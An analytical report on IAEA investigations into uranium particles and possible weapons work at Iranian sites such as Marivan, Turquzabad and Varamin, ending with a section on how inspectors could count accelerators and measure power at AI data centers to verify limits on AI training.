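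The IAEA identified the real site by matching the distinctive shapes of the mountains in ground photographs to commercial satellite images. Inspectors later compared the photographs with the landscape and buildings they saw at the site. The site has an explosives test area and an adjoining support area.

The IAEA assesses from the photographs and other information that Iran carried out several explosive tests at Marivan in 2003. Four used full-scale hemispherical implosion systems, with at least one high-speed camera to record them. On 15 April 2003 Iran also tested shielding meant to protect neutron detectors from a blast. It had developed the detectors and their housing at Lavisan-Shian, the Tehran site it later razed.

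The detectors were for later tests, in which the explosion would set off a neutron source containing a small amount of natural or depleted uranium. The IAEA assesses that Iran planned to make such sources at Marivan, but it does not know whether the planned tests took place there. Albright and colleagues interpret the plan as preparation for a "cold test", a trial of a complete weapon with natural or depleted uranium in place of the weapons-grade core. A cold test would scatter far more uranium than a neutron source would, but the IAEA mentions only small amounts in its account of the plan.

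Iran began demolishing buildings in the support area in July 2019, immediately after the IAEA told it what swipes from Turquzabad had shown. The IAEA asked it to stop on 17 July. In August the IAEA sent questions about Marivan with supporting photographs, and got no answer. It requested access in January 2020, but Iran refused until the two sides reached an agreement on 26 August. Inspectors arrived the next day.

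Samples from the support area contained particles of depleted uranium. The IAEA reported neither particles nor a clean result for the test area, and its inspectors could not enter the control bunker there. The bunker was rubble by the time the IAEA gave Iran the results in January 2021. Satellite images in the Institute for Science and International Security's *More Demolition at the Marivan Former Nuclear Weapons Development Site* show it apparently intact and then, about two weeks later, collapsed.

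Full access to the test area might not have settled much. The IAEA does not claim that the four implosion tests involved uranium, so a clean swipe from the firing point would fit both its account and Iran's. Entering the bunker would have helped mainly by letting inspectors look for cable runs, camera ports or instrument mountings, but the demolition removed that evidence.

### Iran's explanations and the 2023 finding

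Iran said the bunker sheltered bomb disposal staff who were destroying old or faulty munitions. The IAEA rejected this as technically not credible, because staff at a large outdoor range can protect themselves by standing far enough away. That objection is reasonable, but it rests on normal practice, and a cautious team might still have wanted a shelter. A bigger weakness is that Iran's explanation does not account for implosion systems or neutron detectors, so Iran also has to dismiss the photographs of them.

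*Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) calls the photographs inauthentic and says they came from Israel, an enemy state. The source is a fair reason for caution. According to the Arms Control Association, Israel stole a large archive of Iranian weapons documents in 2018 and shared it with the IAEA. However, the match with the landscape is good evidence that the photographs were taken at Marivan, though weaker evidence of what was inside the devices they show.

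Iran also denied sanitizing the support area. It said scavengers had pulled down an abandoned building for its iron, and that all the debris was still there when inspectors came. If so, the demolition did much less harm to the sampling than the clearance at Lavisan-Shian, where Iran had taken the rubble away. But the IAEA lists the demolition among activities consistent with sanitization.

Iran suggested that the depleted uranium came from mining work by another state in the 1960s and 1970s. The ore itself cannot be the source, because it contains natural uranium. The Arms Control Association reports that Iran's explanation included a chemical laboratory at the mine, and that the IAEA called the explanation "possible". People had brought equipment to the site, and industry uses depleted uranium in, for example, radiation shielding. The IAEA noted that depleted uranium is also suitable for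 the neutron sources it believes Iran was planning to make. Because the material is so common, a few particles are not enough to show which explanation is correct.

On 31 May 2023 the Director General told the Board that the matter was "no longer outstanding at this stage". The IAEA had used every measure available to it, and its only remaining questions were ones Iran had not answered. Iran regards the file as closed, but the IAEA said in its 2025 report that "no longer outstanding" does not mean "resolved", and repeated its assessment that Iran had tested full-scale implosion systems at Marivan.

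The 2023 decision specifically concerned the depleted uranium particles. They were the weakest evidence of weapons work at Marivan but the only physical trace of nuclear material there, and the IAEA is in Iran to verify nuclear material. The implosion tests are far more alarming, but the IAEA had no quantity of uranium to trace from them.

### Testing for explosives and metals

Inspectors could test the same swipes for non-nuclear traces. The IAEA had its samples from Parchin tested for explosive compounds as well as uranium, so this is practical. The main difficulty is that weapons programmes use explosives and metals that many other people use too.

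Bergner and Laderman list several explosives known to be used in nuclear weapons. One of the earliest weapons contained RDX mixed with TNT. TATB, which is exceptionally hard to set off by accident, is stronger evidence of nuclear weapons work, but drillers also use it in deep oil wells. Armies use high explosives in artillery shells, bombs and missile warheads, and mining and demolition companies use them too. Finding RDX at an Iranian ammunition plant would therefore be unsurprising.

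Tungsten is an obvious metal to test for, because it is almost exactly as dense as uranium and so makes a good surrogate core. In its 2011 report, the IAEA gave tungsten as an example of the material in Iran's suspected mock-up components. But tungsten is also common in cutting tools, armour-piercing ammunition and radiation shielding. A surrogate core does not need enriched tungsten, so a fragment from an implosion test has the same isotopic composition as one from a drill bit. Analysts would have to rely on the alloy, the shape of the particles and where they were found.

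Finding a common residue may barely change the estimated chance of past implosion tests. To use invented numbers, suppose an analyst puts that chance at 10 percent for a military range, and otherwise expects ordinary munitions work. If RDX would turn up at 95 percent of implosion ranges and 90 percent of munitions ranges, finding it raises the estimate to only 10.5 percent. Melted tungsten droplets mixed with explosive residue would be better evidence. If they would turn up at 60 percent of implosion ranges using tungsten and 20 percent of munitions ranges, finding them raises the estimate to 25 percent, which would be a good reason to ask more questions but not proof.

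These tests are more useful for checking the host's story. Explosive residue in a building that the host calls a grain store would show that something is wrong with that account, even if the real activity was conventional. The absence of residue can also count against a story, as it did to some extent at Parchin. Inspectors need a specific claim to test, so they should ask the host to explain a building before they take samples.

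Explosives may also not persist, because they are organic compounds that sunlight, water and microbes can break down, at rates that vary with the compound and the soil. Uranium lasted 16 years on the ground at Varamin, but an analyst cannot infer from this whether RDX would have lasted as long. Tungsten lasts longer than explosives, but a host that scrapes the ground will remove it too.

For weapons work without nuclear material, instruments are better evidence than residues. Laboratories study implosions with flash X-ray machines, which photograph an explosion through the smoke and metal, and with lasers that measure how fast surfaces move. Bergner and Laderman found no external features that consistently distinguish nuclear from conventional explosives sites, and note that such equipment is not always visible from outside. An inspector with an hour inside might recognise the equipment,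 or at least the concrete housing built for it. But the Additional Protocol requires inspectors to sample first at undeclared locations, although looking first would be far more useful for detecting this kind of work.

### Does the IAEA have a mandate to look?

The case for a narrow mandate starts with Iran's safeguards agreement, which applies safeguards to all nuclear material in the country's peaceful activities for the sole purpose of verifying that nobody diverts it to nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosives. On this reading, the agreement does not cover an implosion test with a tungsten core unless something links the test to uranium or plutonium. The Additional Protocol indirectly supports this reading. It requires states to declare certain work that involves no nuclear material, including making centrifuge rotor tubes, but its list does not include detonators or implosion tests.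 Its drafters chose to extend the IAEA's reach beyond nuclear material only as far as the fuel cycle.

Iran made a similar argument in 2015. It told the IAEA that the conventional military uses of hydrodynamic modelling were not relevant to the Agency, and that Iran was not in a position to discuss them. It also declined to discuss metalworking unless it was specifically for nuclear devices.

Supporters of a broader mandate start from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Article II obliges a state not to make nuclear weapons, and under Article III it accepts safeguards to verify that it is meeting its obligations under the treaty. Supporters can also argue that the IAEA has to judge whether material might go into a bomb, and can hardly do so while ignoring evidence that the state is building the other parts. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program*, safeguards agreements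 empower the IAEA to detect undeclared nuclear activities as well as materials. The two sides disagree about whether an implosion test without uranium is a "nuclear activity".

The broader reading is persuasive about what the IAEA may take into account, since evidence of implosion tests is a good reason to search for undeclared uranium. But the narrow reading is persuasive about what the IAEA can demand, because it is harder to establish a right to enter a site where nobody alleges there has been any uranium.

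The IAEA's conduct fits this distinction, since it cited Security Council resolutions as well as the safeguards agreement for its inquiry into weapons work. A binding resolution of June 2010 required Iran to cooperate on possible military dimensions and to provide access without delay to all the sites, equipment, people and documents that the IAEA requested. Even so, inspectors got into Parchin only under a separate arrangement in 2015. Britain, France and Germany say these resolutions came back into force in September 2025, but Iran, Russia and China deny it.

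The IAEA's second inquiry, which began in 2018, was about nuclear material that Iran should have declared. Iran objected that the IAEA was reopening questions the Board had closed in 2015. The Arms Control Association disagrees, describing the second inquiry as a matter of material accounting that leaves the military file closed. At Marivan, the link to nuclear material was the IAEA's assessment that Iran had planned to use it there. When the Board found Iran in non-compliance in June 2025, its resolution was also about nuclear material. As quoted in Iran International's *Iran announces nuclear countermeasures after IAEA non-compliance resolution*, it faults Iran for failing to cooperate over "undeclared nuclear material and activities".

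The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran tried to close the gap with Section T, a list of activities that were banned whether or not nuclear material was present. Iran promised not to simulate nuclear explosive devices on computers or develop explosively driven neutron sources. It also promised not to develop or use multipoint detonation systems, or certain high-speed and X-ray cameras, if they were suitable for a nuclear device. The deal's Joint Commission could approve the detonation systems and cameras for non-nuclear purposes, subject to monitoring.

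Section T did not say how anyone would check the bans. Yukiya Amano, then the IAEA's Director General, said publicly in September 2017 that his tools were limited because Iran had not promised declarations or access under Section T, as it had under other sections. He added that Russia considered the section outside the IAEA's mandate and that other states disagreed. Supporters of IAEA verification could point out that the Security Council had asked the Agency to monitor Iran's nuclear-related commitments under the deal, without excluding this section. Russia's position had a practical advantage because the text gave inspectors no procedure to invoke. The deal has since collapsed, and the dispute ended without a test case.

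Sampling for explosives or tungsten raises the same legal question on a smaller scale. The Additional Protocol defines the purpose of location-specific sampling as helping the IAEA draw conclusions about undeclared nuclear material or nuclear activities. Inspectors who suspect uranium at a site can argue that other residues on the same swipe help to explain it, but if they suspect only tungsten and explosives, the host has a respectable legal argument for refusing. Parchin is a weak precedent for insisting on such sampling, because Iran agreed to it there under a negotiated arrangement and did not accept a general duty to allow it.

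## What uranium particles prove about a site

Processed uranium in swipe samples can show that nuclear material was at a site without showing that a particular kind of work took place there or that the state is responsible. At Turquzabad and Varamin, the particles are good evidence that nuclear material was present. For its conclusions about the work done and the state's responsibility, the IAEA relied heavily on documents, satellite images and the accounts of a declared laboratory.

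### Presence, activity and responsibility

Uranium particles are evidence that nuclear material was once at a site. The main alternative explanation is that people or equipment carried the particles in. A shoe can bring a few particles into a building, but heavy contamination across a whole yard is much harder to explain unless nuclear material, or something thickly coated with it, was once there.

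Finding uranium particles at a site does not show what people did there. A particle's chemistry may indicate that the uranium went through conversion, but such a particle could turn up in the conversion plant, in a warehouse that stored the plant's equipment, or on the lorry between them. To show what happened at the site, inspectors need evidence about the place itself, such as process equipment, drains or photographs of the rooms in use.

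A state's responsibility for uranium found at a site depends on who brought it there and who knew about it. Iran's safeguards agreement covers nuclear material in all peaceful nuclear activities on its territory or under its control, so Iran must declare uranium it holds for such work even if another country made it. Iran was still at fault for not declaring its own tests at Kalaye, even though imported centrifuge parts there carried highly enriched particles. But Iran could not have declared uranium dust that a saboteur scattered without its knowledge.

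The weight of a finding depends on how well the rival explanations predict it. In this illustration, all the figures are made up. Before sampling, an analyst puts the chance of undeclared use at 20 percent and the chance of an innocent history at 80 percent. The swipes then give a result that would occur 90 percent of the time after undeclared use and 10 percent of the time through innocent contamination. The result is nine times likelier under undeclared use, and the analyst's estimate rises to

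(0.20 × 0.90) ÷ (0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.10) = 0.18 ÷ 0.26 ≈ 69%

If innocent contamination would give the same result 30 percent of the time, the same particles raise the estimate to only 43 percent.

Sabotage differs from other competing explanations because somebody who plants particles wants them to look like undeclared use. Suppose the analyst had also allowed a 5 percent chance that someone planted the particles, and that planting would give the same result 90 percent of the time.

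| Explanation | Before sampling | Chance of this result | After sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undeclared use | 20% | 90% | 60% |
| Innocent contamination | 75% | 10% | 25% |
| Planted particles | 5% | 90% | 15% |

The finding triples the probability of both planting and undeclared use, so undeclared use remains four times as likely as planting. More findings of the same kind would make innocent contamination less and less likely, but they could never raise the probability of undeclared use above 80 percent. To exceed that limit, inspectors need evidence that a saboteur would have found hard to produce.

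### Turquzabad

Turquzabad is a district of Tehran where, according to Iran, businesses store detergents, food, fabrics, tyres and scrap. In September 2018 Israel publicly accused Iran of keeping nuclear equipment and material in a warehouse there. The IAEA began monitoring the site on satellite images but could not confirm the claim at first, and it did not question Iran until January 2019. Iran answered that there was no undeclared material or activity at the site. Inspectors took samples in February, after workers had spent months scraping the ground.

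The first results showed several particles of processed natural uranium, with a composition that suggested conversion. The IAEA reported these to a special Board meeting in November 2019 without naming the site (Albright, Burkhard and colleagues, 2019, *Presence of Undeclared Natural Uranium at the Turquz-Abad Nuclear Weaponization Storage Location*). Later analysis also found particles with altered isotopic compositions. By 2025 the IAEA could suggest a source for some of the particles but not others.

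| Particles at Turquzabad | Likely source, according to the IAEA |
|---|---|
| Processed natural uranium, consistent with conversion | Varamin |
| Natural uranium with distinctive U-234 and U-236 ratios | Uranium metal experiments at the Jaber Ibn Hayan laboratory |
| Low-enriched uranium, some of it at up to 18 percent, with detectable U-236 | No assessment |
| Slightly depleted uranium | None given |

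Iran's first explanation was that the site was a scrap yard that might have received equipment from declared nuclear plants. It mentioned an item once used at its uranium conversion plant, which the uranium production plant at Bandar Abbas had sold and which might have ended up at Turquzabad. The explanation was plausible because particles can stay on equipment for decades. Inspectors could also test it, since they had access to the declared plants.

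According to the IAEA, particles at Bandar Abbas commonly contain certain key impurities, which the particles from Turquzabad lacked. If the equipment had brought in dust from Bandar Abbas, at least some of the particles should have contained them. How strongly their absence counts against this explanation depends on the number of particles, which the IAEA does not give. If half of the particles on the equipment had the impurities, the chance of finding none in a sample of three would be about 13 percent, but in a sample of ten it would be only 0.1 percent. Refining also removes impurities, so dust from the equipment's earlier use at the conversion plant could have lacked them. The absence of impurities is therefore evidence against the equipment as the source of all the particles, but it does not rule out every kind of scrap.

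The IAEA told Iran that its account was "not technically credible", according to The Times of Israel's *Iran response over undeclared site ‘not credible,’ UN nuclear agency says*. Iran had not explained the altered isotopes either.

The isotope match with the Jaber Ibn Hayan laboratory, a declared research site, is more informative. Between 1995 and 2000, staff there made natural uranium metal, almost all of it from uranium tetrafluoride that Iran had imported from a single foreign source. The export papers recorded a small amount of U-236 in this compound, and the IAEA's measurements confirmed it. The IAEA also measured the compound's U-234 content, and the proportions of the two isotopes together serve as a signature. In 2022 the IAEA collected samples while Iran dissolved the laboratory's leftover material. It later compared them with the swipes from Turquzabad and found natural uranium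 particles with the same signature in both sets.

Ore contains almost no U-236, so uranium straight from an Iranian mine could not have produced this match. But a single small particle gives only a rough comparison. If one atom in a million were U-236, an instrument that counts 1 percent of the atoms in a one-micrometre particle would register about 130 U-236 atoms. The error would be about 9 percent, and correcting for hydrogen would increase it. Several matching particles, or a few larger ones, would be much more convincing, but the IAEA publishes neither the ratios nor the number of matches.

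The scrap that Iran described is also an unlikely source for this signature. The laboratory's declared metal and waste were under IAEA seal from 2003 until they went to the conversion plant in 2022, so scrap from that plant could not have picked up uranium from them before inspectors sampled Turquzabad in 2019. An old furnace from the laboratory, sold for scrap before the seals went on, could in principle be an innocent explanation for the match, but Iran has not offered it.

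The particles enriched to as much as 18 percent are the most puzzling. The detectable U-236 in the low-enriched particles suggests that the uranium, or the equipment that handled it, had been in contact with recycled reactor uranium. Second-hand imported equipment could account for that, but the IAEA has not endorsed this or any other explanation. *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (February 2025), an IAEA quarterly report, notes that the work the agency believes took place at Varamin does not explain the isotopically altered particles.

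The IAEA would learn more from the shipping containers once stored at Turquzabad. It believes workers dismantled some there and removed others intact in 2018 to an unknown location. Iran says it dismantled all of them and sent the metal to a smelter, but the IAEA says satellite images do not fully support this account. In April 2025 Iran showed the IAEA a video of workers quickly dismantling a container of the same type, and offered a visit to the smelter. The IAEA was willing to go and take samples, but pointed out that this would not explain where the particles had come from or what had happened to the containers' contents. Uranium on the smelter's slag would show at most that contaminated metal had gone through the furnace.

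### The missing uranium at the Jaber Ibn Hayan laboratory

Iran declared the laboratory's metal experiments only in 2003, after they had ended. Some of the uranium was in solid waste, which is difficult to measure accurately, so the IAEA had to rely on Iran's figure for that amount. When the agency reassessed the material in 2014 with better instruments, it found a small unexplained quantity that was within the measurement error.

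In March 2022 Iran moved the metal and waste to its conversion plant at Isfahan and dissolved them under IAEA monitoring. It declared 302.7 kilograms of natural uranium. The IAEA found more uranium in the dissolving tank than the laboratory had sent. It also found less U-236 in the mixture than expected, because the additional uranium contained none.

The IAEA could use this dilution to work out how much uranium had come from the laboratory. Suppose, with invented figures, that Iran declared 300 kilograms and the tank held 310. If the U-236 share was 90 percent of the laboratory's usual value, 90 percent of the uranium in the tank, or 279 kilograms, came from the laboratory. That is 21 kilograms less than declared, and the other 31 kilograms in the tank came from elsewhere. An inspector who measured only the total would have seen a surplus of 10 kilograms.

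Iran explained the extra uranium as residue from earlier work in the same tank, which it said was common at the plant. That may well be true, but it does not explain the shortage. In February 2024 Iran submitted corrected accounts for the conversion plant, and the IAEA accepted them. The discrepancy was then back at the laboratory, where uranium was missing from the original experiments. In October Iran withdrew the corrected accounts and said the IAEA's results were wrong.

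The Permanent Mission of Iran argues that there can be no imbalance, because the material had been under IAEA seal the whole time. But a seal shows only that nobody removed anything after inspectors attached it. If the waste contained less uranium than Iran declared in 2003, the seal would have preserved the error for 19 years.

The missing amount matters because of Lavisan-Shian, the site that Iran razed. The IAEA believes that the undeclared metal there, about 10 kilograms, came from the laboratory's experiments and that some of it went into making neutron sources. It now says that Iran had more metal available than that. In 2020 and 2021, inspectors searched the laboratory for a uranium disc they had seen in photographs. They did not find it, but could not rule out that it had been melted down and recast as part of the declared stock.

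The IAEA relies mainly on its comparison of material analyses to connect the missing uranium to Lavisan-Shian. The shortage by itself does not show that any uranium went there, because staff could have lost track of some of it or recorded the waste badly. Still, the shortage is valuable evidence because the IAEA measured it in a declared plant, from material that had been in its custody since 2003. It is also the reason inspectors had a reference sample to compare with swipes from Turquzabad, where their access had been brief and late. Ordinary access to declared material therefore helped them understand those swipes better.

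### Varamin

The samples from Varamin contained processed natural uranium, which is consistent with uranium conversion. At first Iran could suggest only sabotage by a third party. It later said that the site had extracted sodium sulphate until 2004, when the business stopped being worthwhile. The IAEA rejected this explanation because its samples, satellite images and other information did not support it.

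Iran rightly replies that the failure to find sodium sulphate does not prove that nobody produced it there. The salt dissolves easily in water, and rain had 16 years to wash it away before inspectors came. But sodium sulphate production does not explain the uranium conversion particles. Even if Iran's account of the business is entirely true, people could also have processed uranium there. The account therefore challenges the IAEA's view of what the site was for, but not the agency's main physical finding.

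The IAEA's account of a pilot plant at Varamin includes much that the particles could not show. It says that the site began in 1997 under the Physics Research Centre, then based at Lavisan-Shian, and that the ore came from the Gchine mine near Bandar Abbas. The IAEA lists solvent for extracting uranium, hydrofluoric acid, another fluorine compound and radiation monitors among the items that staff removed. It says that staff classed five of the 13 shipping containers as essential and eight as non-essential, and that Iran planned to follow the pilot with a larger plant, though the IAEA does not know whether anyone built it.

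None of these details can have come from a swipe. A natural uranium particle can be consistent with conversion, but it does not show a plant's size, its parent organisation or how staff sorted their luggage. Laboratories also cannot date the work from ordinary particles. The IAEA matched ground photographs to the site, as it did at Marivan, and the uranium makes it more likely that the documents about the plant are genuine. But an analyst with only the swipes could say little more than that processed natural uranium had once been there.

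### Iran's case

Iran objected in a June 2025 note to the IAEA, saying that it had searched thoroughly for the origin of the particles at Turquzabad and Varamin and that sabotage was the most probable explanation. On 28 May it had given the IAEA the results of an intelligence investigation. According to Iran, a secret network of Iranians, some with dual nationality, had worked with citizens of at least three other countries to fabricate accusations and might have planted uranium at the two sites.

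This suggestion could be true. A saboteur could carry enough uranium in a pocket to contaminate a warehouse. Israel had a motive. Its agents showed they could operate secretly in Iran when they stole the nuclear archive in 2018, and it publicly named Turquzabad five months before inspectors took samples. The note also accuses Israel of sabotage and of killing Iranian nuclear scientists. Ten days after Iran sent it, Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites.

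In its second complaint, Iran says that the IAEA's main assessments come entirely from documents that Israel fabricated. It argues that an impartial inspectorate should use only verified and uncontroversial sources, not documents supplied by an enemy that has never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In particular, Iran says that the IAEA relied on one poor-quality satellite image to trace containers from Varamin to Turquzabad.

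Iran also maintains that the IAEA has reopened closed files. It says the IAEA declared the question of Lavisan-Shian closed in 2004, and that its Board closed its consideration of all past allegations in December 2015. In Iran's view, a state that has cooperated in resolving a question should be able to rely on the answer.

Iran says it had no chance to respond to several serious claims before the IAEA put them in its May 2025 report. These include claims about neutron sources at Lavisan-Shian, uranium hexafluoride cylinders at Varamin, an isotope match at Turquzabad and the existence of a "structured" nuclear programme. Iran also points out in its note that the same report found no credible signs that such a programme exists now.

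### Testing the claim of sabotage

The IAEA considered the sabotage claim unsubstantiated. Iran had supported it with official documents in Persian, material from Western media and printouts of two emails, but offered no direct evidence that anyone had planted particles at Turquzabad.

Security cameras became central to this dispute. In February 2019 inspectors had noticed an unusually large number of them on a warehouse at the site. At a meeting in March 2022 the IAEA asked whether the cameras had recorded any sabotage. Iran replied that they had gone up only after the publicity of 27 September 2018, so they could not have filmed anything earlier. The IAEA says public sources, including photographs in Iranian media, show the cameras in place before that date. Iran denies that such photographs exist and says the IAEA should have shown them to it.

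Publishing the dated photographs would settle who is right about the cameras, but perhaps not whether there was sabotage. Even by Iran's dates, the cameras were there for almost five months before the sampling, so a saboteur would have had to act before late September or avoid being filmed. Either is possible, particularly if Israel planned the operation before it named the site. Many camera systems also record over old footage, so Iran may have had none left to show by 2022. If the IAEA's photographs are genuine, they damage Iran's credibility more than they weaken the sabotage theory.

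The isotope match is better evidence against sabotage. A saboteur using any convenient uranium would probably not have matched both ratios from the laboratory. To match them, the saboteur would have needed uranium from the same imported batch, taken from inside Iran's programme or from the foreign source, and would have had to plant it years before the IAEA compared the samples. A capable intelligence service could perhaps have done this. But if the match were five times as likely after undeclared use as after planting, it would raise the odds in favour of undeclared use in the earlier illustration from 4 to 1 to 20 to 1.

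Sabotage also cannot explain the missing uranium at the laboratory. If saboteurs planted particles at Varamin too, they chose a site for which the IAEA had separate photographs and documents. Iran says Israel forged the documents, but its account then requires planted uranium, forged documents and an IAEA measurement error. That is possible but considerably less likely than undeclared storage at Turquzabad.

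### Testing Iran's other objections

Iran is wrong to say that the IAEA's assessments come entirely from Israel. Without any of the documents that Israel might have supplied, the IAEA would still have its own swipes from Turquzabad and Varamin, commercial satellite images of the sites, and its measurements of the dissolved uranium. It would also still have the isotope match, because its own staff took both sets of samples. However, it would lose much of its account of the Varamin plant and of the neutron sources at Lavisan-Shian. Those claims depend heavily on whether the documents are authentic, and the IAEA has published too little of them for outsiders to check.

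The objection to reopening closed files is weaker. The IAEA cautioned in 2004 against reading much into its clean soil samples from Lavisan-Shian. Neither the IAEA in 2004 nor the Board in 2015 could have considered particles that inspectors collected in 2019 and 2020. New physical evidence is a good reason to reopen a question, even if the state has answered an earlier version of it.

Iran has a better case when it complains about not being heard. The IAEA acknowledges in a footnote that Iran had only recently learned of the isotope match and might need more time to respond, while Iran says it had received no information about the match. Soldier of the Pen's *Iran response to IAEA board report* (2025), by a longtime IAEA safeguards staff member and consultant, rejects Iran's accusations of political bias but says that some of its points "ring true". An explanation from the laboratory's former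 staff could still matter, for example if they had sold contaminated equipment. But Iran has had years to explain the altered isotopes at Turquzabad, and its only explanation for the uranium at up to 18 percent is sabotage.

The IAEA says it has conclusive evidence that Iran collected and analysed highly confidential IAEA documents. Iran calls the accusation slander. Albright and colleagues add that the documents included questions that inspectors intended to ask. If so, Iranian officials could have prepared answers to fit the evidence, and an answer that agreed with the inspectors' results would be less convincing than usual.

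### Fordow: a disputed particle at a declared plant

The dispute over Fordow in 2023 was much easier to resolve. Iran was using Fordow, a declared underground enrichment plant, to produce uranium enriched to 60 percent. In January 2023 Iran changed how it ran two cascades there without telling the IAEA, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *The IAEA’s Iran NPT Safeguards Report* (2023). A cascade is a group of connected centrifuges that enrich the gas a little further at each stage. Swipes that inspectors took on 22 January contained particles with up to 83.7 percent U-235, close to the roughly 90 percent typical of weapons.

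Nobody disputed that Iran enriched uranium at Fordow. The IAEA needed to know only whether Iran had deliberately enriched beyond 60 percent and kept the product. Iran blamed unintended fluctuations for the particles above that level. This is physically plausible, because the gas at the top of a cascade can become more enriched than planned if operators start or adjust the flow unevenly. A particle that forms during such a spike keeps that composition, even if the product's average enrichment never exceeds 60 percent.

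The particles alone could not show whether there had been a tiny spike in enrichment or a deliberate production run, since both could leave the same dust. But at a declared plant, inspectors can compare the dates of a change with operating records, measure the uranium in the product cylinders and return for more samples. A secret stock of uranium enriched to 83.7 percent would have to appear somewhere in the flow of material or have left the plant unrecorded.

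According to World Israel News' *IAEA closes two probes into Iran nuclear program*, the IAEA closed the case and dropped its questions about the particles at Marivan in the same report. It did so about four months after the sampling. The questions about Turquzabad have been open for more than seven years, although the particles there are much less enriched.

The New Arab's *Iran has uranium particles enriched to nearly bomb grade* quotes the IAEA as saying that the events showed its ability to detect changes in operation "in a timely manner". That is a fair claim about Fordow, where inspectors were already present, but it does not apply to a site they do not yet know about or may visit only once.

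### The June 2025 resolution and the open files

In November 2024 the Board asked the Director General for a full assessment of undeclared material in Iran. He reported on 31 May 2025, and on 12 June the Board found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern* says his report makes a clear and compelling case that Iran broke its safeguards obligations, but links the undeclared work at some of the sites to activities before 2003.

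Iran International reported that the Board's resolution concerns undeclared nuclear material and activities at Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Turquzabad. The Board included Lavisan-Shian even though inspectors never found uranium in the samples from there. It left out Marivan, where they had found depleted uranium, after the IAEA accepted that Iran's explanation for those particles was possible. The Board therefore treated uranium particles as neither necessary nor sufficient for a finding against Iran.

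The Board's finding is about Iran's duty to declare material and cooperate, and does not mean that the Board had proof of a current weapons programme. The resolution's preamble, in the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), commends the agency's "professional, independent and impartial efforts". This praise was a political answer to Iran's charge of bias, since a vote of governments cannot establish where a particle came from.

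Diplomats told Reuters that the Board would need a second resolution to refer Iran to the Security Council, as it had in 2006. The bombing began the next day, and the dispute shifted to what had happened to Iran's enriched uranium. In November 2025 the Board asked the Director General to send his reports to the Security Council in parallel, and he did so with IAEA (2026). Dawn's *IAEA report calls on Iran to fully cooperate, let inspections resume* (2026) describes a later report in which the IAEA again asked what had happened to the uranium.

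No published answer has settled the older questions about Varamin and Turquzabad. The IAEA no longer treats Lavisan-Shian and Marivan as outstanding, but it does not consider them resolved. It still does not know whether Iran used up the undeclared uranium, mixed it with declared stocks or kept it outside safeguards. More swipe samples from Turquzabad's scraped ground would probably not help. Inspectors would learn more by finding the missing containers, examining the laboratory's original records and interviewing the people who worked there, all of which require Iran's cooperation.

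## What inspectors could measure at an AI data center in a short visit

Nuclear inspectors can learn from uranium particles about work that ended years before they came. At an AI data center, most of what inspectors could measure in a few hours is about the site's present state. They could establish fairly reliably how much computing hardware the site holds, and less reliably whether the machines are linked for large-scale training. They could also get some idea of what the machines are doing, but the operator can change that before the visit.

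### What an agreement might ask

Most AI computing runs on AI accelerators, chips built for the calculations used to train and run AI models. The most common kind is the graphics processing unit (GPU). Training uses large amounts of data to adjust a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Inference runs the finished model, for example to answer a user's question. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) describes a proposed agreement that would restrict large training runs but allow inference, so inspectors would need to tell the two apart.

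Such an agreement also needs a threshold. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), negotiators could set it as a total number of operations or as a processing speed, and would have to specify which chips to track. Governments have used both kinds of threshold. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that the European Union places extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications). A US order issued in 2023 and revoked in 2025 required reports on clusters that had fast network links and could perform more than 10²⁰ operations a second.

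*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks: checking that declared uses of AI chips are what the operator says they are, and checking that there are no undeclared uses. A visit to a known data center cannot complete the second task, because the state may have other sites. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) gives the example of small secret data centers that nobody monitors. At a known site, inspectors would want to know how many accelerators there are, whether they are linked for large-scale training and what they are doing now.

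### Counting accelerators

Inspectors need little equipment to count chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, say that inspectors could start immediately by visiting data centers, counting chips and installing cameras to make sure the declared chips stay there. But inspectors need a list to check their count against. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), which deals with American export controls, proposes that they compare the serial numbers of the chips on site with those the company has reported to the US government.

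A full count can take longer than a short visit allows. If a team needed ten minutes to open a server and read the numbers, it would need about 167 hours to check a hall with 1,000 servers of eight accelerators each. If 50 of the servers were missing their accelerators, a random sample of 57 would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them, and two teams could open that many in five hours. If only ten servers were missing accelerators, inspectors would have to open 258 for the same chance of finding one.

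Inspectors who sample from the operator's list can discover that declared accelerators are missing, perhaps because somebody has moved them to a secret site, but they cannot detect accelerators that the operator left off the list. To find those, they have to walk through the building and choose the racks themselves.

A label is also weaker evidence than a working chip. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* describes an inspection at which a defendant in one case posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm. It recommends that inspectors check the credentials of company representatives, look for tampered labels and test whether the equipment works. Inspectors could also time a few accelerators on a known calculation, which a dummy or a much older chip could not finish on time. This would interrupt the owner's work for a few minutes.

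Inspectors could count the accelerators during a short visit. Serial numbers would show what the owner has bought and its mix of chip generations, and opening a server would show its layout. Many owners would probably accept this, since the count reveals nothing about their models. The count is reliable for the day of the visit, but the owner could truck the accelerators away the next morning unless inspectors leave cameras or seals in place.

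### Measuring power and cooling

Inspectors can measure the electricity going into a hall without cutting a cable. A clamp meter closes around the cable and measures the current from its magnetic field, and multiplying the current by the voltage gives the power. An electrician can fit the clamp within minutes if the cable is accessible. Most sites already have meters, so Ansari rates coarse power monitoring as deployable now. It is harder to confirm that the hall has no other supply, such as a generator behind the building.

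The cooling system provides a check, because almost all the electricity that enters a server leaves it as heat. The heat carried away by cooling water is

heat = mass of water per second × 4.2 kilojoules per kilogram per degree × temperature rise.

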